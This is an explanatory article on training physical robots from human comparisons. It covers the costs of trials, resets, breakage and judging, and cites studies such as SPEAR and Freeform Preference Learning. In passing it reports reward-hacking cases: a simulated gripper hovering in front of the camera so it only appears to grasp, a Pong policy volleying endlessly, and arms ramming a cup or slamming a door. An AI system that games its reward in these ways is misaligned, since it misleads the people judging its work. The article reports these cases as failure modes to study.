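# The cost and danger of robot trials when physical systems are trained from human comparisons

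## Why learning from comparisons requires the robot to act

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine to act by asking people which of two samples of its behaviour they prefer. It suits tasks such as folding a shirt neatly, where people can recognise a good result but struggle to define it in numbers. The same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard way of training language models. It is attractive in robotics because a person who could not steer a robot arm through a task can still say which of two attempts looked better.

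People can only compare behaviour that exists, so the robot must act before anyone can teach it, and it must keep acting as it learns. This takes little time or labour in a simulator, but a physical robot needs a full minute to attempt a one-minute task, somebody has to put the objects back afterwards, and a bad attempt can break something. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training twelve robots at once, notes that each physical trial uses up real time, hardware lifetime and human supervision.

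### The training loop

The thing being trained is a policy, the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. One run of a policy from start to finish is a rollout, or trial. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the version of the loop that most later work builds on. It goes like this:

1. The policy acts and produces rollouts. At the very start it is a network with random settings, so the robot flails.
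2. A program cuts short clips from the recordings and shows a person two of them. The person picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program drops the pair.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any stretch of behaviour a numerical score.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its behaviour earns higher scores.
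5. The adjusted policy acts again, and its new rollouts supply the next clips.

The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one to two seconds. They usually began from different situations, because the method does not assume that anyone can return the robot to an exact earlier state. The different starting points make the comparisons harder to interpret, but working without exact resets is realistic for hardware.

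At first, the policy moves at random. A person watching two clips of aimless twitching has little reason to prefer either, and the policy cannot improve until it has a reward to follow. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a bootstrapping paradox in *SPEAR*. Christiano and colleagues accepted this problem in their simulated-robot runs, where a quarter of all comparisons used clips from the untrained network.

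### From verdicts to scores

The reward model never receives a score from a person, only verdicts of the form "this one". To get from verdicts to scores, it relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The reward model scores every moment of a clip and adds the scores up. If the totals for clips A and B are *R* with the matching subscript, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

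$$
P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}
$$

Suppose the reward model gives the three moments of clip A scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, for a total of 1.5, and those of clip B 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, for a total of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. Training then applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. If the person chooses A, the penalty is 0.31 and the scores barely change. If the person chooses B, the penalty is 1.31, and a correction nearly three times as large moves the two totals towards each other. After several hundred such corrections, the scores agree with most of the choices people made.

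The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. Adding the same amount to both changes nothing, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. People also make mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is chosen at random. In the example, this assumption lowers the prediction from 73% to 71%. It also means that the reward model can never give either answer a probability above 95%.

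### Two uses for a rollout

Rollouts supply the clips that people judge and let the policy improve against the reward model, and the second use needs far more of them. To improve, the policy has to try variations, collect a score for each and shift towards the ones that scored well, many thousands of times. The reward model does the scoring without a person, but the robot still has to perform every variation.

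OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes how a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human judgments, which took a person less than an hour to give. Over the same period, the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Each judgment compared two 1.5-second clips, so the person saw about 45 minutes of footage. The other 69 hours or so served only to improve the policy.

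A designer can reduce each use separately. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) moved both into a world model, a network trained on recordings to predict what happens after each action. The person judges clips generated by the model, and the planner tests candidate actions in the model before the robot executes one. Training the world model still requires recordings, possibly in large numbers, though Liu and colleagues point out that one model can serve many users with different preferences.

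Another economy is to reuse old rollouts, and here the standard vocabulary helps. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three arrangements:

- In on-policy training, the current version of the policy produces the rollouts for its own next update. Each update makes the previous batch out of date.
- In off-policy training, every rollout goes into a store called a replay buffer, and the algorithm keeps learning from attempts by earlier versions while new ones come in.
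- In offline training, the algorithm works from a fixed set of recordings and the learner collects nothing new until training is over.

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which was reasonable because they had a simulator. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) judge that PPO, the best-known on-policy algorithm, needs too many samples for real robots. Their method works in batches. It starts with a set of demonstrations, collects comparisons, refits the reward model and the policy, runs the robot for a new round of rollouts, and adds those to the set without discarding any earlier data.

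### Why old judgments go stale

Storing judgments the way rollouts can be stored tends to fail. In this approach, people make all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model is fitted once, and the policy trains against it with no further human help.

A reward model is a network fitted to human comparisons of a limited set of clips. Its scores are grounded in those comparisons when behaviour resembles the clips, and are extrapolations otherwise. For example, suppose an arm is being trained to pick up a cup. In the early clips the hand mostly waves about in empty air, and people prefer the clips where it moves closer to the cup. The reward model therefore scores closeness highly, which is correct for those clips. The policy learns to get closer and closer until it rams the gripper into the cup, which earns the top score even though nobody has ever judged that behaviour. A few new comparisons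 would correct the error, but people can only make them once they have a clip of the ramming, and with a physical robot, getting that clip usually requires the robot to ram the cup.

Christiano and colleagues tried training with only human judgments gathered at the start. The resulting policies performed poorly and sometimes behaved strangely. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the policy maximised that part.

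New comparisons collected during training are of little help to the policy if they show behavior it no longer produces. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined PEBBLE, a popular off-policy method that draws its clips from the replay buffer. In a simple navigation task, two common rules for choosing pairs kept selecting clips of things the current policy no longer did. One rule picks pairs at random, and the other picks those on which several reward models disagree most. The answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they hardly helped the policy. Restricting the choice to recent rollouts worked much better, and on simulated walking tasks, drawing even a fifth of the pairs from the whole buffer made results worse. Running the current policy just to record clips would have given the most up-to-date ones.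 Hu and colleagues used the most recent rollouts in the buffer instead to avoid the extra runs, even though they were working in simulation, where extra runs take little effort.

Training makes this problem worse because it searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, and so tends to find behaviour that the reward model overrates. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour, notes that a scorer can match human judgments on ordinary rollouts and still fail on those that training drives the policy towards. Researchers have measured this effect in language models but, according to the survey, not yet in robots, so estimates of how quickly judgments become outdated on a real robot arm are largely guesswork.

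Fresh judgments can still be wrong, because the person sees only what the camera shows. OpenAI reported that a simulated gripper learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping the object. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

### Copying a demonstrator instead

Behaviour cloning, the main alternative, avoids the loop. A person performs the task, usually by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records what the robot sensed and what the operator made it do at each moment. A network then learns to produce the same actions in the same situations. This method uses no reward model, and the learner performs no rollouts during training. The robot does move while people record the demonstrations, but a competent person controls it throughout, and the team can choose the number of recordings in advance.

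Learning from demonstrations requires someone who can do the task well. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, says that each task usually needs hundreds of high-quality demonstrations, which are slow and costly to collect and beyond the reach of ordinary users. For some behaviours, no one can give a demonstration. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one, and it is hard to imagine anyone steering a one-legged hopper through a backflip. When a robot learns by copying demonstrations, small errors also add up and carry it into situations no demonstration covered.

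Comparisons require far less skill from the teacher than demonstrations do, but they also give the robot far less information. A demonstration specifies an action at every moment of the task, whereas a simple choice between two clips carries at most one bit. Bıyık concludes that a robot learning from comparisons may need more interactions than it would have needed demonstrations. Those extra interactions mean more robot trials, which is why the trials should be counted with some care.

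Offline training can use comparisons if people judge a fixed set of recordings. This requires no new rollouts, but people can only rank what was recorded, and the recordings may not include the desired behaviour.

### What the 2017 experiments consumed

Early figures from Christiano and colleagues show why the method seemed to need so little human time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with more mixed results, and on Qbert the policy trained on human judgments never got past the first level. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so each experiment required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

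The agent spent far longer playing than people spent labelling. Each Atari run lasted 50 million timesteps. At the experiments' rate of 15 steps per second, that is over 900 hours of play, or more than five weeks without a pause, though the simulator completed it in about a day. The computing cost about 25 dollars, while five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage would have cost about 36.

The paper estimates that the reward model cut the amount of human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude. Its closing discussion explains why this matters: "Agent-environment interactions are often radically cheaper than human interaction." That is true of simulators. The reward model lets a few hundred human judgments steer millions of steps, but it does not reduce the number of steps. On a real robot, seventy hours of hopping would fill almost nine eight-hour working days, not counting the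 time spent setting the robot upright.

A language model's rollout is a piece of text. A data centre can generate thousands of answers in parallel within seconds, each from exactly the same prompt, so there is nothing to reset, and a bad answer shown to a paid rater breaks no equipment. Torne and colleagues explain that on-policy algorithms do well in simulation and with language models because rollouts there are not costly. A robot's rollouts happen at the speed of the physical world, and each robot can run only one at a time. Wan and colleagues add that a single wrong action can damage the hardware.

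### The cost of a trial

The expected cost of training from comparisons on a real robot has three parts, and writing them as a sum shows which of them a given technique reduces:

$$
C = N\,(t_{\text{run}} + t_{\text{reset}})\,(c_{\text{robot}} + c_{\text{attendant}}) \;+\; M\,t_{\text{judge}}\,c_{\text{judge}} \;+\; N\,p\,D
$$

*N* is the number of rollouts and *M* is the number of comparisons. The *t* terms are times, and the *c* terms are hourly costs. *p* is the chance that a rollout does damage, and *D* is the average cost of that damage. The first part is the cost of the robot and the person beside it, the second is the cost of the judging, and the third is the expected cost of damage.

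In an invented but plausible example, a robot performs 300 one-minute rollouts, each followed by a minute to reset the scene. If the robot and its attendant together cost 60 dollars an hour, these ten hours cost 600 dollars. Judging 700 comparisons at five seconds each, by someone earning 20 dollars an hour, adds just under 20 dollars. If one rollout in a thousand causes 2,000 dollars' worth of damage, the expected damage adds another 600 dollars. The rollouts and the expected damage each cost about thirty times as much as the judging. In a simulator, nothing would break and the rollouts would cost only computing time, so judging would be a large share of the total.

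Christiano and colleagues found that, for longer clips, judging time grows roughly in proportion to clip length. If a person must watch two full one-minute attempts in turn for each comparison, 700 comparisons take over 23 hours and cost almost as much as the robot time. Shorter clips reduce this cost, but a 1.5-second clip of a long household task may show too little to judge.

The attendant's work is the hard part to automate. *ALOE* (2026), a method for improving large pretrained robot policies with real-world practice, still relies on people to supervise its rollouts, and names automated resets as the next step. Zhai and colleagues instead share attendants among robots. In their system, one person resets scenes on the floor while another takes over robots remotely, and together they look after twelve machines. Each hour of robot operation therefore requires ten minutes of human labour,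 compared with a full hour when each robot has its own attendant.

Averages are a poor guide to breakage when a single accident could end the project or injure someone. What matters then is the chance of at least one harmful event in the whole series. If each rollout carries the same independent risk *p*, that chance is

$$
P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p)^N
$$

If, for illustration, each rollout carried a risk of 1 in 1,000, the risk over 300 rollouts would be about 26%. Over seventy hours of practice in one-minute rollouts, or 4,200 rollouts, it would be above 98%.

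In practice, risk varies between rollouts, and accidents are often related. An untrained policy is probably more dangerous than a practised one, and a flaw that causes one collision is likely to cause another. Every update also changes the policy, so an accident-free record partly reflects earlier versions. Even if the policy stays fixed, it takes many rollouts to show that it is safe. Keeping the chance of harm over 300 rollouts below 5% would require a risk of about 1 in 6,000 per rollout. But 300 rollouts without an accident can only rule out, at 95% confidence, risks higher than about 1 in 100.

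## A robot arm that learns from comparisons entirely on hardware

Wu and colleagues ran the whole training loop on a physical robot, with no demonstrations and no simulator. They trained the left arm of a Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed wheeled robot, to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball. A fixed camera filmed from the side, and a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and answers in text, compared the clips in place of a person. Their method, SPEAR, mainly addresses two practical problems. The robot's early attempts give a judge no basis for preferring one over another, and every wasted comparison means more robot time.

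### Giving the judge something to compare

Clips of an untrained arm's aimless motion are hard to compare because they look alike. To measure how such similarity affects automated judgments, Wu and colleagues showed five vision-language models pairs of frames from recordings of simulated tasks and asked which frame was further along. When the frames were at most five apart, the models declined to answer for 76% of pairs, and only 62% of their answers were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. When the frames were more than 30 apart, the models declined for 28% of pairs, and their answers were almost always correct.

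SPEAR therefore starts with a warm-up reward. Before training, the vision-language model receives a description of the task and the robot's interface, and writes a short program that scores the arm's state. The program may use distances that a real robot can measure, such as the gap between gripper and handle, but no information available only in a simulator. The policy first trains on this score while comparisons accumulate. Once the score has not improved for a set number of rollouts, training switches to the reward model fitted to the comparisons. From then on, the arm mixes in stretches of random motion, less and less often, to keep its clips varied.

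The warm-up reward is too crude to train the policy alone, but it helps a lot early in training. In simulation, a policy trained only on a reward program of this kind opened the drawer in 35% of tests, compared with 86% for SPEAR. Wu and colleagues tested the parts separately on the simulated drawer, using a program that imitated the judge's mistakes. Without the warm-up reward or the random stretches, the policy succeeded 2% of the time halfway through training and 25% at the end. With both, it had reached 93% by the halfway point. With only one of them, it ended at around 70%, with wide variation between runs. Much of the gain is in how quickly the policy learns, which matters most on a physical robot.

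### The time budget

On the real arm, each step moved the gripper by at most two centimetres and took about a second. A rollout lasted 50 steps, after which the arm returned to its starting pose and waited five seconds. After every ten rollouts, the judge received 20 pairs to compare, and the system updated its reward model.

The drawer policy converged after 18,200 steps, which is 364 rollouts. The steps took 18,200 seconds and the pauses another 1,820, so the total is about 5.6 hours. The same arithmetic gives the other two tasks:

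| Task | Steps | Rollouts | Motion and pauses | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 18,200 | 364 | 5.6 hours | 720 |
| Open window | 16,600 | 332 | 5.1 hours | 660 |
| Push ball | 12,600 | 252 | 3.9 hours | 500 |

These figures are lower limits because they leave out the arm's return to its starting pose, the computing time for training, and any manual reset that took longer than the pause. They also leave out the time spent judging. In the simulated experiments, a judge with 78 billion parameters took about 30 seconds per comparison. At that speed, the drawer's 720 comparisons would take six hours, longer than the arm spent moving. The judge for the real robot was about a tenth of that size and presumably faster, but the paper does not report its speed.

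In the tests of separate parts, the simulated drawer runs lasted about a million steps. At one step per second, that many would take 278 hours, or nearly 35 eight-hour days, not counting pauses or resets. The real drawer policy needed less than 2% of that.

The fifty-fold difference can't be read as a gain in efficiency, because the simulated and real arms were measured differently and received feedback at different rates. The simulated figures come from regular tests of 50 rollouts each, whereas for the real arm Wu and colleagues report when each policy converged but no success rate. The real arm also received 20 comparisons every 500 steps, ten times the rate in simulation, where it was 40 every 10,000. More feedback per step makes sense on a real robot, where steps are harder to collect than comparisons from an automated judge. But nobody has shown that the real arm would still learn in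 an afternoon on the feedback schedule used in simulation.

### Unsafe contact

When the arm explored without limits, its main failure was pushing too hard on things, such as the handle. The warm-up reward may contribute to this, because it scores closeness to the handle and so rewards the arm for continuing to press forward, though this explanation is not in the paper.

As safeguards, Wu and colleagues confined the gripper to a region they considered safe and subtracted a small penalty from the reward whenever an obstacle stopped the arm from completing a commanded move.

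The first safeguard works from the first rollout and can keep the arm away from the camera, the table edge or a bystander. It cannot protect the handle, which has to be inside the region for the arm to open the drawer. The penalty does cover the handle, but the arm must push against something and lose reward for it, probably many times, before the policy changes. The paper reports no force measurements and no count of hard contacts with or without the safeguards, so readers cannot tell how much either one helped.

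### How much labour the automated judge saves

Somebody reset the drawer by hand between rollouts. Each rollout and its pause took 55 seconds in total, so this person had to stay near the robot for five and a half hours. The paper does not say who watched for unsafe contact, but the person doing the resets was well placed to do it.

An automated judge removes only the cost of human judging, which on a real robot is usually the smallest part of the total described in the previous section. A person would need between 36 minutes and an hour to judge 720 comparisons at the 2017 experiments' rate of three to five seconds each. The attendant could have done this during the training run, because judging 20 comparisons after every ten rollouts would take at most 100 seconds in every nine minutes, and the attendant spent most of those nine minutes waiting for the arm.

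An automated judge is more useful when the scene resets itself and the robot can safely run alone, because judging may then be the only task that still needs a person. The drawer task met neither condition.

### Saving labels and saving rollouts

World models, described in the previous section, reduce the number of rollouts. Much of the other research has tried instead to reduce the number of labels, the judgments people have to give. This doesn't necessarily reduce rollouts, and some methods need fewer labels only because they run more rollouts.

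PEBBLE, the 2021 off-policy method mentioned in the discussion of stale judgments, reduces robot motion in one way and adds to it in another. Whenever its reward model changes, it rescores every stored rollout, so old experience stays useful and the robot needs less new experience. But before anyone judges any clips, the robot goes through a preliminary phase of exploring varied situations. This makes the first clips different enough to be worth comparing, but the robot has to move throughout. On a real arm, the extra motion could easily outweigh the benefit of asking fewer questions.

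Even so, PEBBLE needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a simulated drawer and up to 50,000 for some other tasks, according to *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022). A program with access to the true reward made these comparisons. A person taking five seconds per comparison would have needed almost 35 hours for the drawer task.

Hejna and Sadigh used a twentieth as many labels as PEBBLE originally had. They first trained the reward model on ten other manipulation tasks using MAML, a method for finding starting weights that a few updates can adapt to a new task. Whenever new comparisons arrived, they reset the model to those weights and refitted it to all the comparisons collected so far. Their method solved nearly all of six new simulated tasks almost every time.

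However, the policy still learned each new task from scratch by trial and error. When real people gave the answers, Hejna and Sadigh let the policy practise for longer between rounds of questions, partly to make up for human mistakes, which meant more rollouts for each label. They trained the policies for their real robot, a Franka Panda arm, in simulation and used the hardware only to test them. In reaching tests, the arm stopped about 6 centimetres from its target, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE. This is good evidence that the learned reward produced policies that transferred better, but the tests did not measure what the method would require if the arm had to do its own practising.

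Simulation can also hide the damage that bad behaviour could do to a real robot. In one of the simulated experiments with human judges, PEBBLE made some progress at closing a door, and Hejna and Sadigh suspect that this was because slamming the arm into the door is enough to shut it.

SPEAR's way of choosing pairs saves robot time. For each candidate pair, a small network estimates the chance that the judge will be able to answer. SPEAR multiplies this chance by the expected information from an answer and favours pairs with a high product. Wu and colleagues counted the comparisons that SPEAR and an earlier method, which picks pairs at random, needed to reach 30% success on the simulated drawer without the warm-up reward. SPEAR needed 960 and the random method 1,640. Excluding pairs that the judge declined, SPEAR used 676 answers and the random method 729, so the saving came mostly from having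 fewer pairs declined.

Both methods collected 40 comparisons every 10,000 steps, so the 680 comparisons that SPEAR saved correspond to 170,000 steps, or about 47 hours of motion at the real arm's pace. The saving in rollouts depends on that fixed schedule. If a designer halved the number of comparisons per step and the policy learned at the same rate, half as many labels would be needed, but the robot would move just as much.

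Estimating answerability also improved the final policies. In a test with a simulated judge, the success rate was 14% when pairs were chosen at random, 21% when they were chosen only for the reward model's uncertainty, 70% when they were chosen only for answerability, and 81% when they were chosen for both. Hejna and Sadigh had also found that pairs that were informative in theory often looked identical to people, so they let people skip them.

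### Wear and breakage in longer runs

The drawer run had less than six hours of motion, which is too short to show much about wear. Longer records exist for robots that learn from hand-written rewards. These records are relevant because a collision does the same damage whether a formula or a judge supplied the reward.

For *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) kept 22 Franka arms practising for 68 days. Each arm tried to insert one kind of object, such as a USB plug, a key or a socket wrench, into a tight opening. Together they made 693,000 attempts of up to five seconds each.

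The damage depended heavily on how the policy controlled the arm. Policies that commanded forces directly, with the forces scaled up enough to push a plug home, did the most damage. They damaged 26 objects under one learning algorithm and 31 under another, each over 33,000 attempts. That is about one object per 1,100 to 1,300 attempts, close to the previous section's illustrative rate of 1 in 1,000. Voigt and Haddadin did not run the next force-controlled setting across all the tasks because it broke too much. Tight insertion is much harsher than opening a drawer, so these rates are probably too high for SPEAR's tasks, but they show that 1 in 1,000 is realistic for some work that people want robots to do.

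The arms crushed USB and HDMI plugs, snapped keys, broke a gripper mount and damaged fixtures. Partial wear was a less obvious problem. A scratched or worn plug slides differently, which slightly changes the task the arm is practising. Voigt and Haddadin inspected the parts before and after every run. When they found damage, they discarded and repeated all the rollouts since the last inspection at which the part was intact. A broken plug therefore also meant losing rollouts made with it, and in a system that learns from comparisons, the judgments of those rollouts would be lost too.

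Their records also list about 200 hours of safety work and upkeep, 200 hours of logging faults and discarding trials, and 50 hours of daily restarts. The records do not show whether these are hours of human work. If they are, the 22 arms needed six to seven hours of work a day, which is only 18 minutes per arm but most of one full-time job, seven days a week.

Voigt and Haddadin used a different design, in which the controller makes the arm yield like a spring and learning adjusts only 33 settings of a hand-built insertion routine. The arms learned every task in under an hour, and they found no damage beyond normal wear. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the springy controller. Still, it favours limiting force in the controller, where the limit applies from the first attempt, over a penalty that the policy must learn to avoid. *Physical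 Atari* (2026), which describes a robot platform built for learning in real time, reports success with a related safeguard, a reflex that responds when a motor draws a high current. The platform can run experiments for weeks without human intervention.

### Getting rid of the person who resets

Long unattended runs usually depend on a task that needs little or no resetting. In the insertion study, a fixture held each socket in place and the gripper kept hold of the plug, so an arm could back out and try again. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with a small four-legged robot that learns to walk in about an hour. The robot earns reward for moving in a set direction, and when it leaves a circle on the floor, that direction flips to point back towards the middle, so nobody has to carry the robot back to the start.

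A loose object is harder to deal with. One solution is to pair two tasks so that each undoes the other. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured the time and human help this takes, using a cheap 3D-printed arm that put a cube in a tray and then took it out again. The policies were trained on demonstrations and did not change during the test. Over 51 minutes, the arm made 79 valid attempts and succeeded in 58. A person stepped in 11 times, sometimes only to place the cube at the start of a session and sometimes because the arm had knocked it out of reach. One repair to the scene took 130 seconds. The robot spent about a quarter of its time returning to its starting pose and checking where the cube was, and roughly another quarter on failed attempts.

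Telrandhe and Sharma also had to reseat the arm's wrist after two sessions of about ten minutes each. As a rough measure of wear, they added up how far all the joints turned, which came to around 8,000 degrees per success. They have not yet checked this measure against motor current or temperature, so it cannot predict when a part will fail. The trial was small and used hobby-grade hardware, and an industrial arm should last far longer.

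SPEAR's drawer task looks like a good candidate for pairing two policies, one that opens the drawer and one that closes it. Until the first policy learns to open the drawer, it mostly stays shut and needs little resetting. After that, the second policy could close it. Closing a drawer was one of the easiest tasks in the simulated tests, so the second policy might not need many rollouts. The window task could work the same way, but in the ball task, somebody would have to pick up the ball if it rolled off the table.

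## People comparing a robot's attempts at household tasks

A judge can see at a glance whether a drawer is open, but seeing that toast reached a plate doesn't show whether the robot served it well. The robot may have crushed the toast, taken too long, or picked it up with its fingers instead of the spatula. Torne and colleagues' method, Freeform Preference Learning, asks people about such qualities one at a time. They tested it in 2026 on a Franka arm with four tasks: plating toast, setting a table, folding a pair of shorts, and putting a cube in one of three bowls.

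The arm's policy began as π0.5, an open vision-language-action model (a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions). For three of the tasks, it also had between 100 and 148 demonstrations.

### Several questions about each pair

An annotator watches two recorded rollouts side by side on a web page and, for each named quality, picks the better one or marks them as equal. For setting the table, the qualities were the placement of the big plate, the small plate, the cup and the cutlery, and the formality of the result. There were ten for folding shorts, including the wrinkles left by each of three folds. For toast, the annotators wrote their own labels, 41 different ones in all, mostly about hygiene, speed or the quality of the plating.

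Suppose a robot uses a spatula in one attempt but drops the toast, and in another plates the toast neatly with its bare gripper fingers. An annotator asked which attempt is better overall must decide whether dropping the toast is worse than touching it, and may decide differently ten pairs later. Separate questions about hygiene and plating would both be easy to answer.

Asking annotators several questions about each pair of videos, instead of one, takes more of their time but no more robot time. Torne and colleagues found that annotators gave each answer about 1.85 times faster this way, because they only had to watch the videos once. At that rate, five answers about one pair take about 2.7 times as long as a single overall verdict.

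The annotators' criteria also changed as the robot improved. In the early rounds of folding shorts, they mostly judged whether the robot made each fold at all. Once it usually did, they compared wrinkles and alignment, which they could hardly have done in rollouts where the shorts were left unfolded.

### One reward model, many scores

A single reward model learns all the qualities. It is a vision-language model with four billion parameters that takes video from two cameras and a question such as "What is the score for speed?". It learns through the same Bradley-Terry formula as for overall comparisons, but with a separate total for each quality, and it ignores ties.

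The next step is to turn scores into behaviour. The reward model scores every recording in the set, good or bad, on every quality. A program then rescales each score *r* using the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the scores across the set:

$$
z = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}
$$

If wrinkle scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, a rollout that scores 8 gets a *z* of 2.0. The program adds these numbers to the robot's instruction, for example "fold the shorts, wrinkle of 1st fold: 2.0, fast: -0.5". The policy then learns to reproduce the recorded actions when given that instruction.

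This is behaviour cloning with scores attached to each recording. A badly wrinkled fold stays in the training set as an example of a low wrinkle score. At deployment, the operator writes high scores into the instruction, and the policy produces the kind of motion that had high scores in training. In the cube task, the operator could choose the bowl by asking for a high score on "orange bowl" and low scores on the other two.

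### Why the robot learned in batches

PPO, the on-policy algorithm that Torne and colleagues considered too wasteful for real robots, changes the policy only a little after each batch of rollouts, so it needs many batches. *VLRLA* (2026) describes fine-tuning the same π0.5 model with PPO in a simulator, with 25 rounds of training on each task. Each round ran 256 simulated robots four times, so each task took 25,600 rollouts. If a real arm took one minute per rollout and another to reset, one task would take more than 850 hours.

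In *$\pi_\texttt{RL}$* (2025), PPO raised π0.5's average success rate on four simulated benchmarks by up to 31 percentage points. The paper still trains π0.5 in simulation before moving it to real robots, and gives PPO's low sample efficiency as the reason.

Copying with scores attached can use any recording, whether it came from a person, an early policy or the latest one, so Torne and colleagues' batches never went out of date. Each task took a few hundred rollouts:

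| Task | Demonstrations | Rollouts | Pairs compared | Qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate toast | 148 | 128 | 295 | 5 |
| Set table | 100 | 270 | 325 | 5 |
| Fold shorts | 138 | 130 | 239 | 10 |
| Cube in bowl | 0 | 400 | 250 | 3 |

At two minutes each, the 928 rollouts would take about 31 hours. The cube task started without demonstrations and used the most rollouts, even though it is the simplest of the four.

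### What the extra questions bought

Torne and colleagues compared their method with two kinds of imitation and two versions of learning from overall comparisons. The errors are standard errors.

| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.15 ± 0.08 | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Cloning plus successful rollouts | 0.65 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 0.25 ± 0.10 | 0.29 ± 0.10 | 0.37 ± 0.04 |
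| Overall comparison, same number of pairs | 0.64 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.25 ± 0.10 | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 0.33 ± 0.04 |
| Overall comparison, more pairs | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 0.19 ± 0.09 | 0.34 ± 0.04 |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.11 | 0.81 ± 0.09 | 0.75 ± 0.04 |

When people gave one overall verdict on each pair of attempts, the robot did about as well as it did by imitation. Its average success more than doubled when people instead answered several specific questions about each pair, with about the same number of pairs. For toast, people gave 295 overall verdicts, or about 2.3 per rollout, compared with 1,477 specific answers, or about 11.5 per rollout. A rollout takes the same robot time and causes the same wear either way, so how much the robot gains from it depends heavily on what people are asked.

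The number of answers can't be the whole explanation. In the "more pairs" version, annotators gave 1,492 overall verdicts on toast, slightly more than the number of specific answers, and the policy still succeeded only 10% of the time. At the measured speeds, those verdicts would have taken nearly twice as much human time. (For shorts, matching the number of answers was too expensive, so annotators gave 1,336 verdicts there.)

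More verdicts may not help, because they can all share the same ambiguity. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, illustrate this with a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is red in every comparison, a reward model can predict every answer from colour alone. They simulated the task with cubes and then swapped the colours. A reward model trained on plain comparisons ranked 60% of the picking pairs correctly, while one also given the reason, "the cube is larger", ranked 82% correctly. Up to ten times as many plain comparisons brought only marginal gains. A program supplied the reasons in these experiments, and people's reasons would be less tidy.

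Overall comparisons worked better in one of Torne and colleagues' own simulations, where a robot had to put bread and then a can into the right boxes without dropping either. Cloning succeeded 4% of the time, while a single overall comparison on each of 70 pairs gave a success rate of 73%. Five questions per pair raised that to 84%, with an error of nine points, so most of the benefit came from the first question. Overall comparisons may have worked better here because the task has a few distinct ways to go wrong, but the simulated policy also used exact object positions and did not have to interpret images.

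Keeping the answers separate also seems to help. In the same simulation, Torne and colleagues averaged the scores from the reward model trained on all five qualities and gave recordings with higher averages more weight in training. Success fell to 18%. This version changed how the policy learns as well as merging the scores, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

Training on separate scores can also produce behaviour that no one demonstrated. In another simulated task, the robot had to put a square nut on the right-hand peg. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When set to place the nut quickly on the right peg, the policy trained on separate scores took about 253 steps, while policies trained on overall comparisons took more than 390. A real robot that could combine existing recordings in this way would not need new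 demonstrations or trial and error to learn the skill.

### Who decides the trade-offs

An annotator answering specific questions may say that rollout A was faster and rollout B more careful without saying whether speed or care matters more. Freeform Preference Learning leaves that decision to whoever chooses the target scores at run time, and Torne and colleagues list automating the choice as future work.

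In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), twelve people compared simulated clips of a robot arm carrying coffee, answering ten questions per task. When the program first named the feature it was uncertain about, such as distance from the laptop, it inferred their goals more accurately and they found the questions easier. But one participant was unsure how much that feature should count against the others. In simulations where only one feature needed clarifying, the focused questions improved results at first, but results then declined as the program collected more answers about that feature and none about how to balance it with the rest.

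Their reason for using simulated clips also applies to physical trials. Running arbitrary motions on a real arm is unsafe without a safety filter, but with a filter, people see only acceptable behaviour. A reward model trained on those clips tends to overrate behaviour that people would reject. Torne and colleagues' annotators judged damage to the surroundings, among other qualities. Damage is worth asking about, but people can compare it only if some rollouts cause more of it than others.

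### Testing the robot takes robot time too

Each of the five methods got about 20 evaluation rollouts on each of the four tasks, which adds roughly 400 rollouts to the 928 used for training. The evaluation rollouts need the same resets and carry similar risks, so they count toward *N* in the cost formula.

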